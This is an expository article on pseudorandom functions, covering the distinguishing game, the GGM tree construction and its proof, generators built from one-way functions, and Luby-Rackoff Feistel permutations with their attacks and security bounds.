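# Pseudorandom functions and the limits of black-box querying

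## What a pseudorandom function is and how it is tested

A pseudorandom function is a function with a short secret key whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones, even when the algorithm chooses the inputs. Cryptographers use such functions to build encryption, message authentication and key management, and complexity theorists use them to prove that some things are hard to learn. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) gave the definition and the first construction. Alan Turing had posed the underlying challenge earlier. *Pseudorandom Functions*, Bogdanov and Rosen's survey of the three decades after that paper, quotes him on a small program he had set up on a Manchester computer, which took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result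 for an untried number.

In that challenge, a builder has to make a function whose answers look random. A querier sends inputs to a function, reads the answers and has to judge what kind of function it is. The querier can evaluate the function but cannot look inside it, so cryptographers call it an oracle, or black box. An algorithm that does the querier's job is called a distinguisher. It is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of the key, or if it takes no more than a stated number of steps.

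### A table too large to store

Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret table that lists, for every possible message, an m-bit string picked by coin tosses. Alice sends each message with its table entry attached as a tag, and Bob checks the tag against his copy of the table. Because the entries are independent, a forger who has seen thousands of tags on other messages still has only a 2^(-m) chance of guessing the tag on a new one.

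The table is too large to write down unless the inputs are short. With n-bit inputs, it has 2^n rows of m bits each, or m·2^n bits in total. Since each bit can be 0 or 1, there are 2^(m·2^n) possible tables. For 8-bit inputs and outputs, the table has only 2,048 bits. For 128-bit inputs and outputs, the sizes that the standard cipher AES uses, it has 2^135 bits.

A pseudorandom function replaces the table with a key of k bits. Alice and Bob both hold the key K, and either can compute F_K(x) for any input x. A k-bit key can select at most 2^k functions, a vanishing fraction of the 2^(m·2^n) that exist. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that even a collection this small can look random. If someone picked 2^k tables at random and numbered them, a random member would almost certainly pass for a random function. But almost no such collection has a fast procedure for computing its members, so it would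 be useless. Goldreich and colleagues therefore required three things: an efficient way to pick a function from the collection, an efficient way to evaluate it given its index, and no efficient way to distinguish it from a random function.

A pseudorandom generator, an earlier and simpler object, is a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Its running time limits how long the output can be, and the tester reads the whole output. The table of a pseudorandom function is far too long for any tester to read, so the tester chooses which entries to look up. This choice gives the tester a great deal of power, and even so, no efficient tester should be able to distinguish the function from a random one.

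### The distinguishing game

*Pseudorandom Functions*, a chapter of Bellare and Rogaway's cryptography course notes, describes the test by imagining a person in a room with a terminal. The terminal is connected to a computer that holds one of two kinds of function.

1. The function family F is public. Everyone, the distinguisher included, can compute F_K(x) for any K and x they like.
2. Before the questions begin, the game fixes what the oracle holds. In the real world it draws a key K uniformly at random, keeps it secret, and answers with F_K. In the random world it answers with a function drawn uniformly from all functions with the same inputs and outputs.
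3. The distinguisher sends inputs and reads answers. It may be adaptive, choosing each input after seeing the earlier answers.
4. It stops and outputs 1 for "real" or 0 for "random".

The distinguisher's advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

Adv(D) = | Pr[D outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[D outputs 1 in the random world] |

The first probability is over the choice of key, the second is over the choice of random function, and both are over any coins the distinguisher tosses. A distinguisher that always outputs 1 has advantage 0. If a fair coin toss determines the world, a distinguisher with advantage a can name the right one with probability 1/2 + a/2, after reversing its answer if it is wrong more often than right.

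The game can run the random world without building the giant table in advance. It starts with an empty table. When an input arrives for the first time, the game draws a random m-bit answer, records it and returns it; when the input comes again, the game returns the same answer. Because the entries of a random function are independent of each other, a distinguisher sees exactly the same distribution whether the game draws them all in advance or one at a time on demand. For a distinguisher that makes q queries, the game stores at most q entries. Cryptographers call this lazy sampling. It also makes proofs easier, because the game draws the answer to a new query only when the query arrives, so nothing the distinguisher did earlier can depend on it.

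Bellare and Rogaway warn that "random" describes how a function is chosen, not the function itself. A draw from all functions is as likely to produce the function that returns zero everywhere as any other particular function.

In the theoretical definition, the advantage must be negligible, meaning that as the key length k grows, it eventually falls below 1/p(k) for every polynomial p. For example, 2^(-k) is negligible but 1/k^10 is not. The definition uses this threshold because a small advantage can be amplified. A distinguisher with advantage a can become nearly certain which world it is in after about 1/a^2 repetitions with fresh keys, and if a is negligible, that number eventually exceeds every polynomial in k. Practitioners work with a fixed key length, so they prefer concrete bounds. A family is (t, ε)-pseudorandom if every distinguisher of size at most t has advantage at most ε. For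 AES, Bellare and Rogaway suggest conjecturing roughly that an attacker who runs for the time of t encryptions and makes q queries has advantage at most c1·t/2^128 + c2·q/2^128, for small constants c1 and c2. That conjecture compares AES with a random permutation rather than a random function, so the game must change.

AES is a block cipher, a practical keyed permutation on blocks of fixed length. Each key gives an invertible function, so two different inputs never produce the same output under the same key, and the fair comparison is with a random invertible function. A pseudorandom permutation is a keyed permutation that passes the same game when the random world holds a uniformly random permutation. To simulate that world, the game draws each new answer from the values it has not yet used. *How to Construct Pseudorandom Permutations from Pseudorandom Functions* (Luby and Rackoff, 1988)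 showed how to build a pseudorandom permutation. The permutation is strong if the distinguisher still fails when it may also send an output and ask for the input that produced it.

A permutation can be secure against forward queries but insecure once inverse queries are allowed. For example, we can take a good pseudorandom permutation whose keys and blocks have the same length, and swap two of its values so that the key K, used as an input, maps to the all-zero block. An attacker limited to forward queries would notice the change only by happening to query K or the one other altered input. With an inverse query, the attacker can send the all-zero block and get K back.

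### A function that fails

Let the key be an m-by-n matrix of random bits, and let f(x) be the matrix times x, with all sums taken modulo 2. For 128-bit inputs and outputs, the key is 16,384 bits long, far longer than any AES key. The function fails badly as a pseudorandom function, even though, over the choice of key, the output for any non-zero input is perfectly random, and so is the pair of outputs for any two different non-zero inputs.

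Because f multiplies its input by a matrix, f(x) XOR f(y) = f(x XOR y) for every x and y, where XOR adds two strings bit by bit without carrying. The distinguisher picks two different non-zero inputs x and y, queries x, y and x XOR y, and outputs 1 if the third answer is the XOR of the first two. In the real world it always outputs 1. In the random world the third answer is an independent random m-bit string, so it matches with probability 2^(-m). The distinguisher therefore achieves an advantage of 1 − 2^(-m) with three queries. If the function returns only one bit, a random function passes the test half the time, but the probability that it passes on twenty fresh triples is below one in a million.

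Bellare and Rogaway need only one query to distinguish the same function from a random one, because a linear function sends the all-zero input to the all-zero output. A builder could hide that by XORing a secret constant b into every answer. This also defeats the three-query test, since the XOR of the three answers is then b rather than zero. But a fourth query, at the all-zero input, returns b itself, so the XOR of all four answers is zero. Without b, the querier can even recover the whole key in n queries, because an input with a single 1 in position j returns column j of the matrix.

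A construction built from a secure function can still fail in this way. Bellare and Rogaway take a secure function F and try to double its output length by joining F_K(x) to F_K(x'), where x' is x with every bit flipped. An attacker who queries x and then x' gets the same two halves in the opposite order. This attack takes two queries and works however secure F is.

A keyed function is not necessarily pseudorandom just because its key is hard to find. The "cipher" that returns its input unchanged reveals nothing about its key, since its answers do not depend on the key, but one query is enough to distinguish it from a random function. Pseudorandomness does imply that the key is hard to find, provided outputs are long enough that guessing one is unlikely. Given an algorithm that finds keys, a distinguisher can run it, pass its queries to the oracle, and check the key it returns against the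 oracle on one new input. If the oracle is the keyed function F, the check succeeds whenever the key is right. If the oracle is a random function, the new answer is a fresh m-bit draw, and it agrees with probability 2^(-m). An attacker's chance of finding the key is therefore at most 2^(-m) plus the advantage of a distinguisher that makes one more query and evaluates F once more, but is otherwise equally fast. Similarly, a learner that can predict answers at untried inputs can serve as a distinguisher.

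### Why the guarantee can only be computational

A querier with unlimited time can distinguish any pseudorandom function from a random one if the function's key is much shorter than its table. The querier asks for q answers of m bits each, then tries all 2^k possible k-bit keys and outputs 1 if any of them reproduces every answer. In the real world, one key always does. In the random world, a given key matches all q answers with probability 2^(-mq), so the chance that any key matches is at most 2^(k − mq). Once mq exceeds k by a modest margin, the querier is almost never wrong.

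This takes very few queries. DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s, has 56-bit keys and 64-bit blocks. Two answers supply 128 bits, and the chance that some key fits two random answers is at most 2^(-72). For an ordinary cipher, the same two answers usually determine the key as well, since a wrong key would reproduce both only by coincidence. The length of the search protects the key. Bellare and Rogaway calculate that trying keys in order takes about 2^(k−1) evaluations on average, or 2^55 for DES and 2^127 for a 128-bit key. Purpose-built hardware can readily complete the DES search, but a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years to search for the 128-bit key.

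A version of the attack that guesses only one key also shows why the definition must allow a small advantage. The querier checks the key against two answers and outputs 1 if it fits. The key fits with probability at least 2^(-k) in the real world and almost never in the random world, so requiring an advantage of exactly zero would rule out every candidate.

### Whether such functions exist

Checking a proposed key against a list of answers is quick. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, so finding the key would be quick and pseudorandom functions could not exist. Proving that they exist would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done.

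Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. A function f is one-way if it is efficient to compute but, given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input that f sends to the same value, except with negligible probability. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), a paper on learning from corrupted data, describes the existence of one-way functions as arguably the weakest assumption in cryptography.

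The proof that a pseudorandom function yields a one-way function is short. Take the function that sends a key K to the answers F_K(1), F_K(2), and so on, for a list comfortably longer than the key. Anyone who could invert it could feed in an oracle's answers and check whether a matching key came out, which does the job of exhaustive search without trying every key. For the other direction, a one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, and a tree of generator calls turns the generator into a pseudorandom function. The equivalence is surprising because a one-way function only has to keep one secret from being reconstructed, while a pseudorandom function has to show no detectable pattern to someone who picks the questions.

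Most computer scientists believe that one-way functions exist, but no one has proved it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow is sure that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good approach to proving it and does not expect a proof in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). Others have become more hopeful. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that a day after writing that, he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Even such a proof might not establish that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP means that some instances of a problem are hard, while a one-way function requires random instances to be hard, and no one knows how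 to derive the second from the first.

Confidence in a particular function rests on years of failed attacks, and it can turn out to be misplaced. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found mathematical weaknesses that had always been present in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms.

### What the definition covers

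If the key of a pseudorandom function is drawn uniformly at random and kept secret, the probability that any given efficient distinguisher outputs 1, averaged over all keys, differs by only a negligible amount from the same probability for a random function. This guarantee can fail if the distinguisher is not efficient, if the key is known or not uniformly random, or if we consider one particular key instead of the average.

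The definition averages over keys, so a pseudorandom function can still have bad keys. If we change a pseudorandom function to return zero on every input when the key is all zeros, it is still pseudorandom, because a random k-bit key is all zeros with probability only 2^(-k). But anyone who draws that key has no protection. The definition also doesn't cover related keys. If we add a key bit that the function ignores, the new function is as pseudorandom as the old one, yet two keys that differ only in that bit give the same output on every input.

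The key K must also be secret. Anyone who knows K can compute F_K(x), compare it with the oracle's answer, and distinguish F_K from a random function after a query or two. Bogdanov and Rosen contrast this with the random oracle model, a common shortcut in which designers analyse a protocol as if it used a random function and then substitute a concrete function whose full description is public. Pseudorandomness does not justify that substitution, because it depends on a secret key.

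The definition implies that passing tests is weak evidence of what is inside a box. A querier can prove from three answers that a box is not linear. But a box that runs a short program with a 128-bit secret and a box filled in by coin tosses can both pass every test the querier has time to run.

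## Building a pseudorandom function from a generator

Goldreich and colleagues built their pseudorandom function by applying a pseudorandom generator repeatedly along a path through a binary tree. The bits of the input determine the path. The generator only has to double the length of its seed.

### The tree

Let G be a generator that takes a k-bit seed s and returns 2k bits. Write G0(s) for the first half of the output and G1(s) for the second half. The key K is a random k-bit string. To compute F_K(x) for an n-bit input x:

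1. Set s equal to K.
2. Read the next bit of x. If it is 0, replace s with G0(s). If it is 1, replace s with G1(s).
3. After the last bit, output s.

For the input 101, the first bit is 1, so we apply G to K and keep the second half, G1(K). The next bit is 0, so we apply G to that value and keep the first half, G0(G1(K)). The last bit is 1, so the output is G1(G0(G1(K))).

We can picture K at the root of a tree. A node labeled s has a left child labeled G0(s) and a right child labeled G1(s). With three-bit inputs there are eight leaves, one for each input from 000 to 111, and the answer to 101 is the label we reach by going right, left and right. Filling in the whole tree would take seven generator calls, but one answer takes three. With 128-bit inputs, one answer takes 128 calls, and we never store the whole tree. MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography Lecture 4* compares this with the older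 way of stretching a generator, a chain that yields one more bit with each call. Reaching the last of 2^n entries in the chain takes about 2^n calls, while reaching any leaf of the tree takes n.

An attacker can choose inputs that share most of their path. For example, the answers to 100 and 101 are the two halves of a single generator output. The security proof must show that such related answers still look independent.

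### Replacing one level at a time

For one-bit inputs, security follows directly from the definition of a generator. The two possible answers are the halves of G(K), which no efficient test can tell from 2k random bits. Two-bit inputs are harder because the second level uses G0(K) and G1(K) as seeds. These only look random, so the definition, which assumes a truly random seed, does not directly apply to them.

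Kalai's (2025) proof in *Lecture 7* gets around this with a sequence of games between the real tree and a random function. In game 0, the oracle uses the real tree. In game i, the nodes at level i have independent random labels, and the oracle computes the labels below them with G. In game n, the leaves have independent random labels, so the oracle is a random function. If p_i is the probability that the distinguisher outputs 1 in game i, its advantage is |p_0 − p_n|. This is at most the sum of the n gaps between neighbouring games, so it is enough to bound each gap.

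Games i−1 and i differ only in how the labels at level i are generated. In game i−1, each pair of siblings at level i is the output of G on a random seed, while in game i it is 2k random bits. Anyone who can tell these games apart can therefore tell a collection of generator outputs from random strings. But level i contains 2^(i−1) pairs, which near the bottom of a 128-level tree is far more than any algorithm could write down. Kalai points out that the claim we would like to use, that many generator outputs together look random, is false once the number of outputs exceeds every polynomial.

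Lazy sampling solves the problem. Each query follows one path and so passes through one pair at level i. A distinguisher that makes q queries touches at most q pairs, and the others never need labels. Kalai uses this to turn the distinguisher D into an algorithm B that attacks the generator. B receives a list of q strings of 2k bits each, which are either all generator outputs or all random, and it answers D's queries itself:

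- When D queries x, B looks at the first i−1 bits of x. If they are new, B takes the next unused string from its list and assigns the two halves to the two children of that node. If an earlier query began with the same bits, B reuses the string it took then.
- B lets bit i of x choose one of the halves, applies G along the remaining n−i bits, and returns the result to D.

D interacts with exactly game i−1 if the list holds generator outputs, and with game i if it holds random strings. B's advantage therefore equals the gap between the two games.

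To bound B's advantage, we replace the generator outputs in the list with random strings, one at a time. Each replacement makes a difference of at most ε, the generator's bound, so replacing the whole list makes a difference of at most qε. There are n levels, so the distinguisher's total advantage is at most q·n·ε, which is how Lynn states the theorem in *The Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali Construction*. Bogdanov and Rosen get a slightly better bound of ((n−1)q + 1)·ε, because the first level has only one pair.

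### The bound in numbers

Suppose ε = 2^(-100), inputs have 128 bits, and the attacker makes 2^40 queries, about a trillion. Since 128 is 2^7, the bound is 2^(40+7−100) = 2^(-53), or about one in nine quadrillion.

The value of ε depends on how long the generator's attacker may run. B has to run D and also make up to n generator calls for each query, or 2^47 calls in this example. So an attacker that runs for at least that long must have an advantage of no more than 2^(-100) against the generator. A generator with 128-bit seeds cannot meet this requirement, because an attacker who tries 2^47 seeds finds the right one with probability 2^(47−128) = 2^(-81). With ε no smaller than that, the bound on the tree is no better than 2^(-34). Reducing ε to 2^(-100) requires seeds of at least 147 bits.

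Bogdanov and Rosen's version of the theorem has a further loss because they measure an algorithm by its circuit size. Their B needs on the order of n·q² gates just to check whether a prefix has come up before. They note that a machine with random-access memory can do this check much more efficiently.

The factor q reflects a real attack, not just a weakness of the proof. An attacker can query q/2 pairs of sibling leaves, store the answers, and then guess seeds. Every node uses the same public generator, so the attacker can compare the generator's output on each guess with all the stored pairs at once. With 128-bit seeds, 2^40 queries and 2^47 guesses, at least one guess matches a stored pair with probability about 2^(39+47−128) = 2^(-42). This is about 2^39 times the probability of success against a single generator output with the same number of guesses.

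### Depth and width

Each generator call depends on the result of the previous one, so extra processors do not speed up a single evaluation. A wider tree reduces the number of calls. If the generator returns d blocks instead of two, each node has d children and each step uses up log2(d) bits of the input. With sixteen children per node, a 128-bit input takes 32 steps. The generator must then produce eight times as much output per call, unless it can compute one block without the others. Bogdanov and Rosen recommend wide trees for generators that can compute blocks separately.

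Another remedy, due to Leonid Levin, is to shorten the input first. The key includes a secret hash function h, and the answer to x is F_K(h(x)). h only has to make collisions unlikely. The secret-matrix function of the previous section, which an attacker can break with three queries, is good enough because the attacker never sees its output. If h returns m bits, q different inputs collide with probability at most about q²/2^(m+1). To keep this probability to 2^(-53) for 2^40 queries, m has to be 132. Hashing therefore doesn't help with 128-bit inputs, but it cuts the work for a one-kilobyte message from 8,192 steps to 132.

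In the asymptotic theory, where q is only polynomial, the depth can fall to any function that grows faster than log k. Beimel, Malkin and Mazor (2024) proved in *Structural Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* that trees cannot be much shallower than this. They considered black-box constructions, which use the generator only by calling it, and allowed a different rule for choosing children at every level. If each node has a constant number of children and the depth is slightly below log k, the resulting function need not be pseudorandom even when the generator is secure. A stronger goal is to carry exponential security over from the generator to the function. *Hardness Preserving Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* achieves this with on the order of √k calls, provided the attacker makes at most 2^√k queries.

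Constructions that are not trees might need fewer calls. In *Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions*, Alon, Dinur and Venkitasubramaniam (2026) showed that a construction that fixes all its generator calls in advance needs at least on the order of k/log k or n/log n calls, whichever is smaller. Their result assumes that the number of times the security proof runs the attacker does not depend on how many queries the attacker makes. Without that assumption, nobody has ruled out a construction that calls the generator just once. Specific algebraic assumptions allow much shallower functions.

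### Where the generator comes from

A generator that stretches a k-bit seed to k + 1 bits is enough to start with. We can output one of those bits, use the other k as the next seed, and repeat. After k calls we have k output bits and a k-bit final state, which together are twice as long as the original seed.

Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that any one-way function yields a generator. Their construction calls a one-way function on N-bit inputs on the order of N^11 times, according to *Counting Unpredictable Bits* (Mazor and Pass, 2023). For N = 128, that is about 10^23 calls, ignoring constants. Later constructions need slightly more than N^3 calls and a seed of slightly more than N^4 bits, or about N^3·log N bits if the calls may depend on each other. Mazor and Pass reduced both the number of calls and the seed length by a further factor of log² N, which gives roughly 43,000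 calls for N = 128.

Mazor and Pass begin with a random N-by-N matrix M of bits, and output M·f(x) followed by M·x, where f is the one-way function. Suppose every output of f comes from about 2^r inputs. Then f(x) contains about N − r bits of randomness, and roughly that many bits of M·f(x) look random. Someone who knows f(x) still has 2^r candidates for x, so about r bits of M·x are also unpredictable. Together these give N bits, no more than x contained. But f is one-way, and an algorithm that could predict the next few bits of M·x could be used to invert it. This adds on the order of log N unpredictable bits, so the total exceeds N. The rest of the construction repeats this step on many independent inputs and hashes the results to combine the small surpluses into one string longer than the seed.

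These constructions make far more calls to the one-way function than the best known lower bound. Holenstein and Sinha showed in *Constructing a Pseudorandom Generator Requires an Almost Linear Number of Calls* that any black-box construction needs at least on the order of N/log N calls. If the one-way function is exponentially hard to invert, however, Mazor and Pass's construction needs only slightly more than log N calls.

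Practitioners skip the one-way function and assume that some fast function is a good generator. *The Multi-user Constrained PRF Security of Generalized GGM Trees* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular choice based on AES with a fixed public key. G0(s) encrypts s and XORs the result with s. G1(s) flips the last bit of s and then does the same. Without the XOR, anyone could recover s by decrypting either half of the output, because the key is public. The tree takes 128 AES encryptions for a 128-bit input, while AES with a secret key takes one. People therefore use the tree mainly where they need its structure, as in the Bitcoin wallet standard BIP32, which derives a hierarchy of signing keys from one root.

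Applications like these can use many trees. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a two-party computation uses about 2^26 trees, so 2^14 such computations use 2^40. An attacker trying to break any one of them can test each guess against all the roots, and succeeds after about 2^88 guesses instead of 2^128. Guo and colleagues propose giving each tree its own random AES key, which is still public, so that each guess tests only one tree. They prove that this restores almost all of the lost security, in a model that treats AES as an ideal cipher. They also found that using trees with more branches halves the computation but makes keys that work on all inputs except one 50% larger.

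### Inputs of different lengths

The proof assumes that all inputs have the same length. If the function also accepts shorter inputs, an attacker can distinguish it from a random function with two queries. The answer to a short input x is the label of an internal node, and that label is the seed for everything below it, so F_K(x0) = G0(F_K(x)), where x0 is x followed by a 0. The attacker queries 1, applies G0 to the answer, and compares the result with the answer to 10. The two values always match for the tree construction, but match with probability 2^(-k) for a random function. After the first query, the attacker can also compute the tree function on every input that begins with 1.

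The remedy is to ensure that no valid input is a prefix of another. One way is to put the message's length in front of it, in a field of, say, 64 bits. If one encoded message were a prefix of another, both would start with the same length field, so they would be equally long and hence identical. The field adds 64 steps. The proof then works as before, because no label the attacker receives is also a seed for some other answer.

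Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk (1996), in *Pseudorandom functions revisited*, studied the cascade, a faster variant of the tree. It uses a function f that takes a key and a b-bit block and returns a new key. To process a message, it applies f to the key and the first block, uses the result as the key for the second block, and continues to the end. With one-bit blocks, this is the tree. With 512-bit blocks, a one-kilobyte message takes 16 steps. As with the tree, anyone who knows the answer to a message can add blocks to the end and compute the new answer without the key. The cascade is pseudorandom if f is pseudorandom and no queried message is a prefix of another.

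A designer can also leave the messages unchanged and hide the final value by passing it through f under a second, independent key. The attacker then never sees a value that the cascade would use as its next key. The authentication standard HMAC is a variant of this design.

### When the key is public

Once K is public, the answers no longer look random, but other tasks might still be hard. For example, finding an input that a random function maps to all zeros is infeasible, because each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. Cryptographers call a keyed function correlation intractable if even someone who holds the key cannot feasibly find an input and output that satisfy a relation this rare.

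Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that no keyed function has this property in full if its inputs are at least as long as its key. Their proof uses a relation that holds between x and y when y is the function's output on x with the first k bits of x as the key. This relation is almost impossible to satisfy for a random function, but anyone who knows the key K can satisfy it by choosing an x that begins with K.

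That argument does not work for inputs shorter than the key. *The GGM Construction does NOT yield Correlation Intractable Function Ensembles* (Goldreich, 2002) proves that the tree can fail there too, even when the key holder's goal is as simple as finding an all-zero output. Goldreich designed a generator whose outputs look random, but if a label in the tree starts with t zeros, then at least one of its children starts with t or more zeros, and often with t + 1. To find an all-zero output, the key holder searches down from the root and at level i keeps only the nodes whose labels start with i or i + 1 zeros. On average there is less than one such node per level, so the search is fast, and it succeeds with probability at least 1/10. Someone without the key sees only the leaves and cannot search this way. Goldreich designed the generator for this purpose, so the result does not show that a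 tree built from AES fails in the same way.

However, Bogdanov and Rosen report that, for some parameters, the tree remains weakly one-way when the key is public. This means that, given K and F_K(x) for a random input x, every efficient algorithm has a noticeable probability of failing to find any input with that output. When keys, inputs and outputs all have n bits, this probability is at least 1/n^(2+δ), for every constant δ > 0 and large enough n. This guarantee is weak, since at n = 128 the formula gives less than one failure in 16,000 attempts.

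To simplify the proof, we first assume that, for every key, each n-bit string appears exactly once among the leaves. Given two strings that are either the halves of a generator output or random, we pick a key, use the inverting algorithm to find the leaf labelled with the first string, and check that leaf's sibling. If the strings came from the generator, the sibling is labelled with the second string at least half the time that the inversion succeeds, but if they are random, it almost never is. A good inverter would therefore break the generator. For an ordinary generator, many leaves can share a label while other strings never appear, and the argument proves a much weaker result. It still proves full one-wayness if no string appears on more than polynomially many leaves, or if nearly every string appears on some leaf. Whether any generator produces such trees is an open question.

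## Turning a function into a permutation with Feistel rounds

The tree in the previous section gives a function, but encryption needs a permutation, because the receiver must be able to recover the original block. A random function on 64-bit strings misses about 37% of the possible outputs and sends several inputs to many of the others, so a pseudorandom function cannot simply replace a block cipher. A Feistel network, named after the IBM cryptographer Horst Feistel, turns functions on n bits into a permutation on blocks of 2n bits that can be decrypted without inverting those functions.

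### The Feistel step

Split a block into a left half L and a right half R of n bits each. For any function f from n bits to n bits, the Feistel step is

(L, R) → (R, L XOR f(R))

To undo the step on an output (S, T), we read off R = S, compute f(S), and recover L = T XOR f(S). For example, if L = 1010, R = 0110 and f(0110) = 0011, the step gives (0110, 1001), and we recover L as 1001 XOR 0011 = 1010. Undoing the step doesn't require inverting f, so the step is invertible even if f sends every input to the same value.

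Luby and Rackoff took the Feistel step from DES, which IBM developed for the US National Bureau of Standards. DES splits each block into 32-bit halves and applies 16 rounds, each with a 48-bit key derived from the main key. Luby and Rackoff wanted to know whether this structure contributes to security or is only believed to. They kept the step but replaced the DES round function, which they considered far from pseudorandom, with a pseudorandom function keyed independently in each round. Their theorems therefore support the design rule behind DES but don't prove that DES is secure.

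### One, two and three rounds

Each round computes one new half-block from the previous two:

- X = L XOR f1(R)
- Y = R XOR f2(X)
- Z = X XOR f3(Y)
- W = Y XOR f4(Z)

The output is (R, X) after one round, (X, Y) after two, (Y, Z) after three and (Z, W) after four.

An attacker can distinguish one round from a random permutation with a single query, because the left half of the output is a copy of R. For two rounds, the attacker needs two queries that share R. If the left halves of the inputs are L and L', and the left halves of the outputs are X and X', then X XOR X' = L XOR L', since f1(R) cancels. The attacker can check this equation, which holds for a random permutation with probability of only about 2^(-n).

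With three rounds, X no longer appears in the output, and the network is a pseudorandom permutation. But it is not a strong one. Luby and Rackoff break it with two forward queries and one inverse query:

1. Query (L, R) and (L', R), and call the answers (Y, Z) and (Y', Z'). The attacker cannot see X or X', but knows that they differ by d = L XOR L'.
2. Ask for the input that produces (Y', Z' XOR d). Running backwards, the network first computes Z' XOR d XOR f3(Y'), which equals X' XOR d, or X.
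3. The network then computes the right half of the input as Y' XOR f2(X). Since f2(X) = R XOR Y, this half is Y' XOR R XOR Y, which the attacker can predict from the first two answers.

A random permutation would match the prediction with probability of about 2^(-n).

### The collisions behind the proof

To see why three rounds resist forward queries, suppose first that the round functions are truly random. If the q queries produce q different values of X, then f2 gets a new input every time, and each Y is a fresh random string. If the Y's also differ, f3 gets a new input every time, and each Z is fresh too. The network then behaves as a random function would.

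We still need to bound the probability that an X or Y repeats. Two queries with the same R must have different L's, so their X's differ. If the R's differ, f1 gives them independent random values, and the X's agree with probability 2^(-n). Two Y's with different X's also agree with probability 2^(-n). There are q(q−1)/2 pairs of queries and two kinds of collision, so the total probability is below q²/2^n.

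An adaptive attacker might try to choose queries that make two of the X's collide. Luby and Rackoff rule this out by reordering the random choices. They first fix random strings for all the answers, which determines every query the attacker will make, and only then draw the values of f1. As long as no collision occurs, the attacker learns nothing about f1 from the answers that could help cause one.

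To finish the proof, we replace the truly random round functions with pseudorandom ones, one at a time, as in the proof for the tree. This adds at most 3ε to the bound, where an attacker's advantage against each function is at most ε.

Luby and Rackoff stated that a fourth round makes the permutation strong, but they omitted the proof. *On the Construction of Pseudorandom Permutations* (Naor and Reingold, 1999) gives a short proof that treats both directions alike. For each pair in any list of q input-output pairs, we can compute X from the input with f1, and Y from the output as W XOR f4(Z). The network produces the pair exactly when f2(X) = R XOR Y and f3(Y) = X XOR Z. If all the X's differ and all the Y's differ, these are 2q independent conditions on n random bits each. Whichever direction each query went, the conditions all hold with probability 2^(-2nq), which is also the probability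 that q independent random answers match the list.

As before, the probability of a collision among the X's or the Y's is below q²/2^n. Another q²/2^(2n) accounts for the difference between independent random answers and a random permutation, which never repeats an output. The three-round attack no longer works because the attacker has to see Y' and send it back, and the fourth round hides Y'.

### Replacing the outer rounds

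In this proof, the first and last rounds only have to make collisions in the middle unlikely. Naor and Reingold therefore replaced them with a pairwise independent permutation, which takes much less computation. One such permutation treats the block x as an element of a finite field with 2^(2n) elements and maps it to a·x + b, where a and b are secret and random and a is not zero. This sends any two different inputs to a uniformly random pair of different blocks. The bound stays the same, but each encryption calls a pseudorandom function twice instead of four times.

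The two middle rounds in this design can use the same function. In a plain Feistel network, that would be a serious mistake. If all rounds of a three-round network use the same f, an attacker can query (L, R), get (Y, Z), and then query (Z, Y). The second query retraces the first in reverse, so the answer is (R, L). Claus Schnorr had once suggested that this network was pseudorandom. Naor and Reingold report that three rounds are still insecure if each round applies f a different number of times.

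### How many queries four rounds can bear

For 128-bit blocks, n is 64. An attacker who makes q = 2^20 queries sees about 17 megabytes of encrypted data, and q²/2^n is 2^(-24), or about one in 17 million. At 2^32 queries, or about 69 gigabytes, q²/2^n reaches 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. That query count is the birthday bound for 64-bit half-blocks, far below the 2^64 queries at which repeated values become likely among whole 128-bit blocks.

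Three and four rounds do fail at about this point. Patarin's *Luby-Rackoff* describes attacks that count coincidences. For three rounds, the attacker collects random inputs and their outputs (Y, Z), and counts the pairs of queries for which R XOR Y is the same. Since R XOR Y = f2(X), two queries can agree either because their X's are equal or because f2 sends different X's to the same value. Each happens with probability about 2^(-n), so the network produces roughly twice as many coincidences as a random permutation. With 2^35 queries and n = 64, the expected counts are about 64 for the network and 32 for a random permutation, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

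For four rounds, the attacker keeps R fixed, varies L, and compares the values of L XOR Z, which equal f3(Y) XOR the constant f1(R). Two queries give the same value if their Y's are equal or if f3 maps different Y's to the same value, which again doubles the count of matching pairs. Neither attack needs inverse queries. An attacker who can query in quantum superposition needs far fewer queries to break three rounds.

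### What more rounds buy

Adding rounds can raise the security limit from 2^(n/2) queries towards 2^n, but not beyond. Maurer and Pietrzak explain why in *The Security of Many-Round Luby-Rackoff Pseudo-Random Permutations*, using the same bit-counting argument that shows an attacker with unlimited computing power can defeat any short key. Here the key is the tables of the r round functions, which hold r·n·2^n bits. Each answer from a random permutation on 2n bits supplies more than n bits until nearly all of the permutation's table is used up, so r·2^n queries are enough for such an attacker to distinguish the Feistel construction from a random permutation.

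In 2003, Maurer and Pietrzak proved that the ceiling can be approached. Against 6r − 1 rounds, an attacker who makes q queries in both directions has advantage at most

q²/2^(2n−2) + q^(r+1)/2^(r(n−3)−1)

With r = 4, which means 23 rounds, the network withstands close to 2^(4n/5) queries. For 128-bit blocks and 2^40 queries, the 23-round bound is about 2^(-43), while the four-round bound is useless.

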